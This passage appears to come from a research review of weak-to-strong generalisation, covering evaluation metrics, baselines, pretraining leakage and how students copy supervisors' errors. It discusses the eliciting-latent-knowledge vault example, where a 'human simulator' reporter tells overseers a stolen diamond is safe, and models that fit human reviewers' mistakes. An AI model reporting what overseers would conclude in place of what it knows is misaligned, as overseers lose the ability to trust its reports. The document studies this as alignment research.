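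The theorem assumes that the student already has the knowledge, so it can explain how elicitation could work but can't be evidence that the knowledge is there. It also assumes that the teacher has almost found the right direction, and the teacher's remaining error limits the student's guaranteed accuracy on the task. The main benefit is that the student learns quickly without forgetting its other skills. No one could confirm the assumptions about the small set or the teacher without knowing the true direction.

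### When training on weak labels never reaches the truth

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary training on weak labels. In its framework, the strong student already contains several possible ways of responding, called concepts, and the labels should lead it to use the right one. One example is teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate using answers from Falcon 7B, a weaker model whose answers are in the right style but often wrong.

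Training pulls the student towards the teacher's labels, while the limits on fine-tuning keep it close to the original model. Let *w* be the weight on the labels and 1 − *w* the weight on the original model. If both are biased, meaning that their errors wouldn't shrink with more data, then on average:

student's error ≥ *w*² × (teacher's squared bias) + (1 − *w*)² × (original model's squared bias) + a term that is never negative

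If the squared biases are 0.2 for the teacher and 0.3 for the original model, the first two terms add up to at least 0.12, whatever the weight and however many labels there are. The bound still allows a student to beat its teacher, whose error is 0.2, so a gain doesn't show that the method would reach the truth with unlimited data.

The result is different if the teacher is careless rather than mistaken, so that its labels are noisy but unbiased. A student that gives no weight to the original model then approaches the truth as the number of labels grows, though it needs more labels than it would if they were correct. Without ground truth, nobody can tell a careless teacher from a mistaken one by its labels alone, because a consistent mistake looks just like a consistent correct answer.

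Somerstep and colleagues suggest *refinement* instead. They put some of the weak model's answers in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the training questions, and train it on those answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* extends the theory and finds that refinement also doesn't, in general, fully converge on the truth, because the strong model may keep giving some weight to the wrong concepts. The paper constructs another procedure that does converge, but describes it as idealised and possibly impractical. All of these results assume that the strong model contains the right concept, which can't be confirmed without correct answers.

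### How much a gain says about hidden knowledge

Since models with no hidden knowledge can beat their teachers, a gain alone doesn't establish elicitation. The theorems concern simple models, often with squared error and carefully chosen data, and a language model that learns to judge helpfulness from a few thousand labels is surely using something it learned earlier. But it might be using only an ability to tell different kinds of response apart, and learning which kinds people prefer entirely from the labels.

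A gain is still weak evidence of elicitation. As an invented example, suppose elicitation and averaging seem equally likely beforehand, and that students would beat their teachers in 95% of experiments if elicitation were at work and in 80% if only averaging were. Observing a gain then raises the probability of elicitation from 50% to 54%. A larger gain might be stronger evidence, but only if there is a reliable estimate of how much averaging could achieve. Oliveira and Paquette have such a limit for their networks, where the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, but nobody has shown that it applies to language models.

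The two processes can also occur together. If a student has an internal feature for "poisonous", training may find it by averaging over many labels. The student could then correctly classify even the three species that the mistaken teacher always gets wrong. Correct answers where the teacher is consistently wrong are much better evidence of elicitation than the student's overall gain.

In one example from the pirate experiment, Falcon was asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun* and answered John Wayne. GPT-3.5, with some of Falcon's other answers in its prompt, correctly named Paul Newman in the same pirate style. The style came from Falcon's answers, but the name almost certainly came from GPT-3.5's own pretraining.

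### Controls that separate averaging from elicitation

An *equal student* is a fresh copy of the pretrained model the teacher was made from, trained on the teacher's labels. If it beats the teacher by as much as the strong student does, the gain doesn't depend on anything extra the strong model knows.

*Matched noise* means correct labels to which as many random errors have been added as the teacher made. Like the difficulty control in *Trust Functions*, it keeps the share of wrong labels the same, but it changes which labels are wrong.

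The two controls are most informative together. Here is an invented set of results for a teacher with 70% accuracy:

| Student | Trained on the teacher's labels | Trained on matched noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal student | 71% | 88% |
| Strong student | 80% | 94% |

The equal student gains 18 points with matched noise, so it can average out random errors very well. It gains only one point with the teacher's labels, so a model of that kind can't average out most of the teacher's real errors. The strong student's 10-point gain must therefore come mostly from something the larger model adds. This could be knowledge of the answers or features that make the teacher's mistakes harder to fit. If the equal student had scored 79% on the teacher's labels, there would be little reason to credit the strong student with extra knowledge.

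But a gain by the equal student doesn't prove that averaging caused it. The teacher may have failed to use all the knowledge in its pretrained model, and the student, which starts as a copy of that model, could have recovered some of the rest.

*Several teachers* would help with both of these ambiguities. Researchers could train, say, ten teachers on different samples of correct labels and sort the test items by how many teachers got them wrong. Averaging might explain the student's success on items where the teachers disagree, but it is a less likely explanation on items that all ten get wrong. The student might still get some of these right by extending a simple rule from similar items, so researchers should check whether a student only as strong as the teachers does so too.

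Finally, researchers can vary the *number of weak labels*. If the labels contain independent random errors, accuracy should keep rising as the student gets more of them. If the student already knows the answers, it may need only a few labels to identify the task, and accuracy should level off early. But a trained model makes consistent errors, and a student given enough of its labels can learn to copy them. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's lead over its teacher. Comparing only two sample sizes could therefore show a rise, a fall or no change for the same student, depending on the sizes chosen.

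## What the student already knew: prompting baselines and pretraining leakage

In the earlier example, the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 72%, so PGR is 0.6. Suppose the strong model, given a carefully written prompt, scores 75% on the same test before fine-tuning. Training on the weak labels then made the model three points worse, even though a PGR of 0.6 looks like a success. The prompted model would itself have a PGR of 0.75 if it counted as the student.

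If a sentence of instructions elicits the student's knowledge just as well as the weak labels do, the student's lead over its teacher is no evidence that weak supervision works. The student's score should be compared with the best score the same model can reach without the weak labels. A poor baseline prompt makes the labels look useful when they only made up for the prompt. But choosing the prompt with the best test score from hundreds requires correct answers, which supervisors wouldn't have in a hard alignment case.

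### Prompting instead of training

A *zero-shot* prompt contains the question and sometimes an instruction, and a *few-shot* prompt adds some solved examples. Burns and colleagues tried both on seven of their language tasks, with a short instruction for each. The SciQ instruction, for example, was to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Most models did poorly with either kind of prompt, but scores rose steeply with model size. In the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples rivalled fine-tuning on correct labels for many of the tasks.

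The researchers then put the teacher's labels in the few-shot prompts. The teacher's errors made students do worse than they did with correct labels. But for the largest students, prompting with five weak labels worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. Fine-tuning generally worked better than prompting only with the added confidence term.

Another of their results suggests that weak labels can improve the student. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the average accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels rose from 72% to 78%, so the correct answers had become easier to read from the model's activations. But the comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned on shuffled labels, so the improvement may have come from training on the questions rather than from information in the weak labels.

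### Untrained scores that are too low

EleutherAI's account of its 21 datasets describes no test of the untrained student, but *EnsemW2S* (2025) includes one. Its method combines several small teachers, each trained with more weight on what the earlier ones got wrong. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, learns from correct labels on half the training questions and from the teachers' labels on the other half. The table gives the percentage of test questions the student answered correctly.

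| Student's training | Science (ARC) | Cause and effect (Quartz) | Mathematics (Math-mc) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.5 | 60.0 | 24.7 |
| Correct labels on half the questions | 56.0 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| The same, plus one teacher's labels | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| The same, plus the combined teachers' labels | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Ceiling | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

The student trained with one teacher scored 38 points higher in mathematics than the untrained model, but the untrained score is suspiciously low. On a separate set of four-option high-school mathematics questions, the untrained model got 23.7% right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and the trained one got 52.6%. The untrained model could probably already do much of the mathematics, but the prompt didn't get it to answer properly.

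The second row is a better baseline. Over that baseline, one teacher's labels added 0.7 points in science, 1.5 in cause and effect, and nothing in mathematics. The combined teachers' labels added between 2.1 and 4.6 points. So weak labels helped when they were good enough, but nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model came from the correct labels.

### Random labels

Solved examples in a prompt show a model the subject and the form of the answer as well as the labels. Researchers can find out how much the labels contribute by keeping the questions and assigning the labels at random.

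Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested Llama models that had only been pretrained. They measured the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with many correctly labelled examples. A few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of that gap. When the task was to pick the more helpful of two responses, one example with a random label came within a point of the score with correct labels.

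Labels mattered more on school mathematics, where the model had to judge proposed solutions. Accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and rose to about 68% with correct ones. A score of 61% with a weak teacher's labels would therefore not be evidence that the student had used them. When the model had to tell whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, a few random labels even lowered accuracy well below its zero-shot level.

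Linear probes need a control of the same kind, since even a random direction in a model's activations may partly separate true statements from false ones. Canavan and colleagues included random probes and zero-shot prompts among their baselines. In one test, the model had to rank sequences of computer commands by whether they were malicious. They trained a probe only on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this probe achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, while neither baseline exceeded 0.75. That is good evidence that the easy labels contributed to the score, although the same procedure scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

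### Labels that the model writes itself

A stronger baseline does without a supervisor altogether. In label-free elicitation, the model labels the training examples itself, and researchers then train it on the result or put the labels in its prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that fit together:

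score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same mathematics problem, both labelled correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts with random labels on about eight examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score improves. Early on, it also keeps some labels that lower the score, which makes it less likely to get stuck with a poor set of labels.

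Wen and colleagues compared the resulting labels with GPT-4o's labels and with correct ones. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of Llama models that learned from each set of labels.

| Task | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | Correct labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

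If the model can score within about a point of the ceiling using its own labels, a weak teacher can add almost nothing. On the mathematics task, a student whose teacher scores 60% could reach 76%, a PGR of nearly 0.9, and still fall below the label-free score.

Tolerance for wrong labels doesn't seem to explain this result. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels, the corrupted labels did considerably worse. Burns and colleagues had found that random errors did less damage than a weak teacher's consistent ones, but here random errors did more damage than the student's own, which at least fit its understanding of the task.

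#### How far to trust these results

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, a user would not know when to stop the search. But much simpler label-free methods did almost as well as the published ICM results. One made the model's predictions consistent with one another, then added them to its prompt as examples. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples.

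The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the consistency rule used the correct answers. It required all the wrong answers to a question to receive the same label. For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that confidently labels Rome correctly also gets the other three right, because the rule ties their labels together.

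Prompts also affect the baseline. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. With correct labels, they measured about 78% instead of 80%. The gap that any training could close therefore shrank from about 15 points to about 3. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that differences in the prompts were partly responsible. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to produce numbers.

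The close match between label-free methods and correct labels also depends on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, training on correct labels gained around ten points on the mathematics and helpfulness tasks, while label-free methods mostly gained nothing. They think so many correct labels probably teach the model something new. That makes larger training sets a better test for weak labels too, because a teacher can then add something beyond eliciting what the student already knows.

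*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why label-free methods succeed. It shows mathematically that searching for coherent labels amounts to preferring explanations that are simple under the pretrained model. If so, the method can only find distinctions that pretraining has already made simple. An experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this prediction. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model which of two poems was better. Label-free elicitation did no better than guessing, since neither the task nor what the model had learned about good poems indicated that the sun mattered. Someone has to supply that information, and even unreliable labels might be enough.

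### Where a supervisor's labels add something

A weak teacher may also know things that its student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes to this complementary knowledge how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. If the two models' errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions, so combining their knowledge could explain a score of 75%. But if the teacher gets right everything the student does, that figure is only 70%, and combining their knowledge can't explain the score.

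On average, the students in that study were more accurate than both their teachers and the same students before training on the weak labels. This is better evidence that the weak labels helped than any PGR, though a random-label control would make it stronger.

Human labels can add something too. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that the model labelled itself, and another on the same comparisons with high-quality human labels. A third reward model scored assistants trained with the two reward models about equally on average. But in direct tests, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets where most of the other reward models were close to chance, it was right 66% of the time.

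### Pretraining leakage

A student that clearly beats every label-free baseline may still owe its success to something that would be missing in a hard alignment case. Burns and colleagues call this problem *pretraining leakage*. The student's pretraining data contain human work at the level the experiment treats as beyond supervision. In the SciQ experiment, for instance, a small model stands in for a supervisor who often can't answer simple science questions. But people had been answering such questions online for years, and GPT-4 very probably learned from their answers.

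Leakage is broader than contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the pretraining data. Researchers can search for copies of the questions and remove them, but the textbooks and forum posts that explain the same science remain in the data.

This matters because human writing connects facts to the words people use to judge them. A model pretrained on thousands of discussions of a common security flaw has learned both what the flaw looks like and that people call it insecure. A few labels with the word "insecure" can then elicit the whole concept. Suppose a superhuman model discovers a kind of flaw that no person has described. It may represent exactly what the code does, but nothing in its pretraining data connects this to the word "insecure". The model would have to learn that connection from the labels, and the human reviewers who write them would miss the flaw every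 time.

Leakage probably makes current results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues conjecture that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning, since prompts may work especially well for tasks that resemble the pretraining text. If they are right, prompting baselines are also higher than they would be in hard alignment cases. A weak-label method that only matches prompting today could then beat it on knowledge that nobody has written down.

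Leakage can also happen after pretraining. Burns and colleagues gave their reward models extra training on conversations in which some responses came from people or stronger models, so this training exposed the students to work above the teacher's level.

Wen and colleagues give several reasons to worry less about contamination in their experiments. They changed the format of two of the datasets, the comparisons they used to train the Claude reward model were not in its pretraining data, and the untrained Llama models scored close to chance, with 48% on mathematics and 50% on helpfulness. The last reason is weak, because the same mathematics model reached 77% after training on its own labels. The relevant knowledge must already have been in the model, wherever it came from. The other reasons concern copied questions and don't address the broader problem of leakage.

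### AlexNet as the teacher

Burns and colleagues tried to show that weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't require leakage. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were networks trained with DINO, a method that uses only unlabelled images. The students' training included no category names, so leaked labels couldn't have helped them.

The researchers left the students unchanged and trained a linear layer on top of each, using 40,000 images that AlexNet had labelled. They then tested the students on another 10,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

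| Student | Teacher | Student after training | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The student certainly learned something from the weak labels here, because an untrained student can't name any of the categories and would guess right about once in a thousand tries. The experiment also counters the claim that students beat their teachers only when those students have seen people perform the task.

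The experiment is much weaker evidence that labels can draw out superhuman knowledge. The linear layer may have just averaged out AlexNet's mistakes, which requires the student to tell spaniels from other things but not to know anything about them that people don't. People can recognise spaniels too, which is why the test has correct labels to score against. Unlike "spaniel", a judgement such as "this plan would deceive the user" may not pick out cases that look alike. Burns and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and call for more systematic work on leakage.

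### Designs that reduce leakage

One option is to use questions that a model can't answer just by memorising its pretraining data, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did for chat preferences, mathematics and code in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They ran zero-shot prompting, a label-free method and ordinary training on weak labels, and most of these baselines had a PGR of only about 0.2. The models and tasks differ from those of 2023, so reduced leakage is only one possible reason for the low figure. In the same study, a method that relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much worse. A good result in one subject may therefore depend on how much the student can already do in that subject without labels.

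#### Questions settled after the training cut-off

A model can't have read the answer to a question that was still open when its pretraining data ended. Researchers could ask the student to forecast later events, or to find security flaws that went unnoticed in older programs until after the cut-off. They could then compare its results with those on equally difficult questions from before the cut-off. If training improves the student much less on the newer questions, leakage probably contributed to the gain on the older ones.

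The checkpoint experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* come close to this for one model, Pythia. EleutherAI collected Pythia's pretraining text in 2020, and the study tested the model on preference data from 2022. Later checkpoints still beat their teacher, so copies of the test items can't explain the result. But people were writing about what is helpful or harmful long before 2020. A cut-off date excludes the test answers from the pretraining text, but it doesn't exclude the kind of judgement they require unless that is also new.

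#### Invented facts and skills

Researchers have more control if they make up the knowledge themselves. They could invent safety rules for an imaginary machine, train a strong model on documents about them, and give a weak teacher only some of the rules. The teacher would then label designs as safe or unsafe, making consistent mistakes wherever it lacked a rule.

One copy of the strong model could be trained on documents that include verdicts on particular designs, as human text usually does. Another could be trained only on descriptions of how the machine behaves and when it causes injuries, from which the same verdicts follow. If both copies recover from the teacher's mistakes equally well, elicitation doesn't depend on having seen the verdicts. If only the first does, leakage is a serious problem for the usual experiments.

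The main difficulty is that invented knowledge may be unnaturally easy to elicit. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often leaves traces in a model's activations that researchers can detect even on unrelated text. Mixing the invented documents with much more ordinary text might help. The experiment also needs the untrained and random-label baselines, since a model just trained on documents about one imaginary machine may guess what the questions are about.

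#### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Some neural networks learn chess or Go by playing against themselves, without any human games, so none of their knowledge about a position comes from human writing. A researcher could train such a network on a weak player's labels and check the results against exhaustive tables, which give the correct outcome for every chess position with only a few pieces.

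A chess network already outputs an estimate of who is likely to win, so if the task were to predict the winner, that output would be a nearly unbeatable baseline. A better test would use something the network was never trained to output, such as whether a particular piece is trapped. Training on the weak player's labels would then have to draw out information that the network may already use to choose moves.

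Researchers could compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers. They would train both versions to judge solutions, using the same weak labels. If reinforcement learning makes the model far better at solving problems but hardly improves the weakly trained judge, the new knowledge is harder to elicit than what the model learned from human text.

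## Imitating the supervisor instead of learning the task

Training rewards a student model for matching its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that has learned to predict those labels repeats the teacher's mistakes, even on questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

A positive PGR doesn't rule out imitation. Perfect imitation gives a PGR of 0, but imperfect imitation can give a positive one. In the earlier example of 1,000 functions, one student beat its teacher by applying the teacher's standard without the teacher's random mistakes.

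### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this failure with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after a given sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted videos look good. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't predict the video. So people train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

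People train a reporter to answer questions about a diamond in a vault, using scenes simple enough for them to answer with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers on every training scene, but after a theft that fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

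The problem arises in this easy-to-hard design even though the labels are correct. Mistaken labels make it worse, because the simulator reproduces the mistakes and so fits the training data better than the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside, because they thought people could probably make them rare enough and that getting the translator would be hard even with none.

With perfect labels, the outcome might depend on which reporter is simpler. The document illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and think in terms of objects that move and collide. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. A simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave,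 and the length of these rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is the shorter program if the objects are large enough.

None of this shows that real training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work even in the worst case, and they found it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate. But researchers can tell a simulator from a translator only on items that the teacher gets wrong, and only if they know the right answers.

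### Counting copied mistakes

Researchers who have correct labels can measure how often the student agrees with its teacher on the items the teacher gets right and, separately, on the items it gets wrong. In this invented example, the teacher gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no items right. The comparison model starts from the same pretrained model as the students but is trained on a small number of correct labels instead of the teacher's labels.

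| Model | Agrees where teacher is right (of 700) | Agrees where teacher is wrong (of 300) | Agrees overall | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Student A | 690 | 230 | 920 | 760 |
| Student B | 610 | 150 | 760 | 760 |
| Comparison model | 595 | 135 | 730 | 760 |

Both students have the same accuracy, and so the same PGR. Student A repeats 77% of the teacher's mistakes and student B repeats 50%. The comparison model makes 45% of the teacher's mistakes without any chance to copy them, presumably because the same items are hard for both models. So there is good evidence of imitation in student A and very little in student B.

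On yes-or-no items, the student's overall agreement with the teacher is also a rough sign of imitation. It exceeds the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of the teacher's mistakes. With more possible answers, the student and teacher can both be wrong in different ways, so researchers should count only identical wrong answers as copies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure that does this and also adjusts for chance. For yes-or-no answers, ignoring how confident the models are, it reduces to:

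similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. In the example, the expected share is 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.24, or 0.604. The similarity to the teacher is 0.80 for student A, 0.39 for student B and 0.32 for the comparison model.

#### What the students of 2023 copied

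Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. On the yes-or-no tasks, this means the students repeated more of their teachers' mistakes than they made new ones. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, because they had trained all the students to match the teachers' labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The added confidence term reduced agreement further, mostly on items the teacher got wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the students' own accuracy, so those students repeated fewer than half of their teachers' mistakes.

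Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Some of the trend may also arise because larger models are right more often, which a comparison model of each size would reveal. The theory of Xu and colleagues raises a less comforting possibility. In it, a larger student can come closer to the average of many teachers, so it would copy fewer of one teacher's mistakes but still imitate the ones that all the teachers share.

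#### Later results with open models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* divided test items by whether the teacher and the ceiling model got them right. On items that only the ceiling model got right, students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated about 28% of the teacher's mistakes that a model of their kind could have avoided. These students were trained with the confidence term, so students trained without it might have repeated more.

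The students got 42.2% of the items right that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The paper attributes this to knowledge that the teacher passed on. That is probably part of the explanation, but two training runs of the same strong model rarely make exactly the same mistakes, so a second ceiling model would also get some of these items right. Subtracting its score from the students' would give a better estimate of what came from the teacher.

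Students gained more on tasks where their errors had differed more from the teacher's before training. The correlation between similarity of errors and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The same study compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If a future teacher and student are both highly capable, they may share many mistakes before training begins, which will make it harder to tell which ones the student copied.

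### Copying over the course of training

Ordinary overfitting happens when a model memorises particular examples, usually after seeing them several times. But in the 2023 reward-modelling experiments, some students' accuracy fell during their first pass through the data, so they must have been learning a pattern in the teacher's mistakes that carried over to new items. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should become a perfect copy of the teacher if it has unlimited labels. In practice, students get a limited number, which may be too few for an exact copy.

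The confidence term seems to slow the copying. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, using the correct answers instead of the teacher's labels to decide when to stop ordinary training raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points. With the confidence term, the gain was only about 5 points, because the student's performance dropped less late in training.

Researchers can measure how often a student agrees with its teacher on new items without correct labels, but agreement rises both when the student learns the task and when it learns the teacher's mistakes. How closely the student fits the training labels is no better a warning sign. Oh and colleagues show that when data are scarce, a student that overfits its teacher's labels can still generalise well or fail, depending on how much data it has.

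### Teachers with chosen mistakes

Experimenters can't directly choose which mistakes a small model makes, so Burns and colleagues created their own weak labels by flipping as many correct labels as a real weak teacher would have got wrong. They flipped random items in one set, and the longest or the shortest questions in others. They also made sets where they flipped the items on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was correct and most confident.

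The labels mentioned earlier had the same error rate but produced very different students. When the errors were on the longest questions, a model could copy them using question length alone, and students picked them up much faster than a real teacher's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training instead of declining later.

The researchers also made the teacher's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that presented the label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. Ordinary students then had an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence term, the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although some tasks still showed a real gain. This is an extreme case, since a supervisor's verdict wouldn't normally appear in the question, but it shows how much the confidence term's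 success depended on the teacher's mistakes being hard to copy.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

These experiments suggest that a teacher's error rate is a poor guide to how good its student will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for students that learn by linear regression on fixed features. Some of a teacher's errors follow patterns that the student can represent, and the student inherits these in full. It filters out the rest. In the simplest case, using average squared error:

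teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + error the student would make even with correct labels

Suppose the last term is 0.5. If one teacher has an error of 5 and the student inherits 1 of it, the student's error is 1.5. If another teacher has an error of 3 and the student inherits all of it, the student's error is 3.5. The less accurate teacher is therefore the better choice. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an example in which the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

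*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about high-dimensional linear regression. A student copies the teacher's precision on whatever it learns well and suppresses much of the teacher's random error elsewhere. But if the teacher can't represent part of the truth, the student may discard that part too, even though the student could have learned it.

Nobody can work out the inherited part from the teachers' labels alone. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, teachers' labels and resulting students, but different correct answers. Training on the first teacher's labels reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. A procedure without correct labels must make the same decision in both, so it will do badly in at least one, however many teacher labels it has.

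A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose which teachers to use. The number needed depends on how many teachers are being compared, not on how many features the student has. However, a random sample of correct labels may miss a rare kind of case entirely. The theory covers only linear students and squared error, and the experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed set of teachers with patterned errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34. Li and Cai leave open whether the correlation is as low for real teachers.

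### When the teacher learned from different data

A teacher's mistakes also depend on its training data. Most photographs of cows show them in pastures, and most photographs of camels show them in deserts. A classifier that relies partly on the background will do well on typical pictures and badly on the minority, such as a cow in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked what happens when minority examples are more or less common in the teacher's training data than in the student's.

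Their theory uses linear models whose pretrained features are good enough for the task, so the teacher's errors come from limited, noisy training data. Let *a* be the minority's share of the teacher's data, *b* its share of the student's data and *t* its share of the test. If the two models represent the groups in completely different ways and the student has unlimited labels, the errors are proportional to:

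teacher: *p* + (*t* − *a*)² × *S*

student: 1 + (*b* − *a*)² × *S*

*S* measures how distinct the two groups are in the teacher's representation, and *p*, which is at least 2, measures how complicated that representation is. The squared difference between the group shares in the student's and the teacher's data therefore adds directly to the student's error.

Suppose *p* is 2, *S* is 20, and the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data and half of the test data. The teacher's error is 2.2. A student whose data are also 40% minority has an error of 1. If the minority makes up only 10% of the student's data, the student's error is 2.8, so it does worse than its teacher even with unlimited labels. With these shares and this *p*, this student does worse than its teacher whenever *S* is above 12.5.

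Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets with similar traps. In one, the background usually indicates the type of bird, and in another, a person's age usually indicates their gender. They used five pretrained vision models as teachers and students, training only the final layer. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from the original, lopsided data, students gained on all four datasets if their own data were equally lopsided. They gained less as their data became more balanced, so balancing only the student's data to correct the bias would have made the student worse.

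Their remedy is to train the student once in the usual way, keep the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again on those. The second round uses a loss that punishes strong disagreement with the teacher less severely:

loss = (1 − *c*^*q*) / *q*

Here *c* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, and *q* is between 0 and 1. If *c* is 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, while this one is about 1.4 with *q* at 0.7. The method works without information about which images belong to the minority. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with an average relative gain of 4% to 12%, depending on the set of images.

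All three failures occurred when the teacher's data were lopsided and the student's were balanced. In that setting, the confident examples tend to exclude the minority, which makes the student's data more like the teacher's. Excluding the minority works when it still resembles the rest in the ways that matter. I would worry much more about doing this in code review, where the unusual programs that a student is unsure about may include the dangerous ones.

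Burns and colleagues gave the teacher and the student halves of the same dataset, so any minority group of examples probably had about the same share in both. In Liu and colleagues' theory, a student with enough labels always gains under this condition. Human reviewers learned from code written by human programmers, but they would be labelling code written by an AI system, which may contain quite different proportions of unusual cases. Experimenters could test how much this matters by varying the minority's share separately in the teacher's and the student's data.

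### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

Predicting human text requires predicting human opinions and misunderstandings. Pretraining therefore gave GPT-4 strong reason to learn how people would answer a science question, but little reason to learn how a much smaller model would. Burns and colleagues call this difference *imitation saliency*. A future model trained on human labels may already represent "what a person would say" very clearly, so fine-tuning would only need to find that representation.

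Christiano and colleagues noticed the same problem in their vault example. The predictor needs a good model of human behaviour, and if the reporter trains together with it, the reporter seems almost certain to reuse that model. They chose not to focus on this, because simulating a person might be simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge even if the reporter had to learn the human model from scratch.

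Simulating particular people is already an ordinary use of language models. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) gives Claude Opus 5.5 the transcript of an interview with someone and asks it to answer survey questions exactly as that person would. This requires only a prompt and no special training.

If Li and Cai's account roughly holds for language models, the 2023 students filtered out many of their teachers' mistakes because they couldn't easily represent them. A model that represents human judgement well could also represent human mistakes, and would inherit more of them as it got better at predicting people. The trend towards less copying in larger students could then reverse.

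There are reasons to doubt that a model would imitate its supervisor so fully. Human text contains corrections, expert opinions and arguments about who is right as well as common mistakes, so the truth may be just as salient to the model. People also disagree, and some of their errors are slips. But when reviewers consistently make the same mistake, a model fits their labels better by predicting their judgements than by judging correctly.

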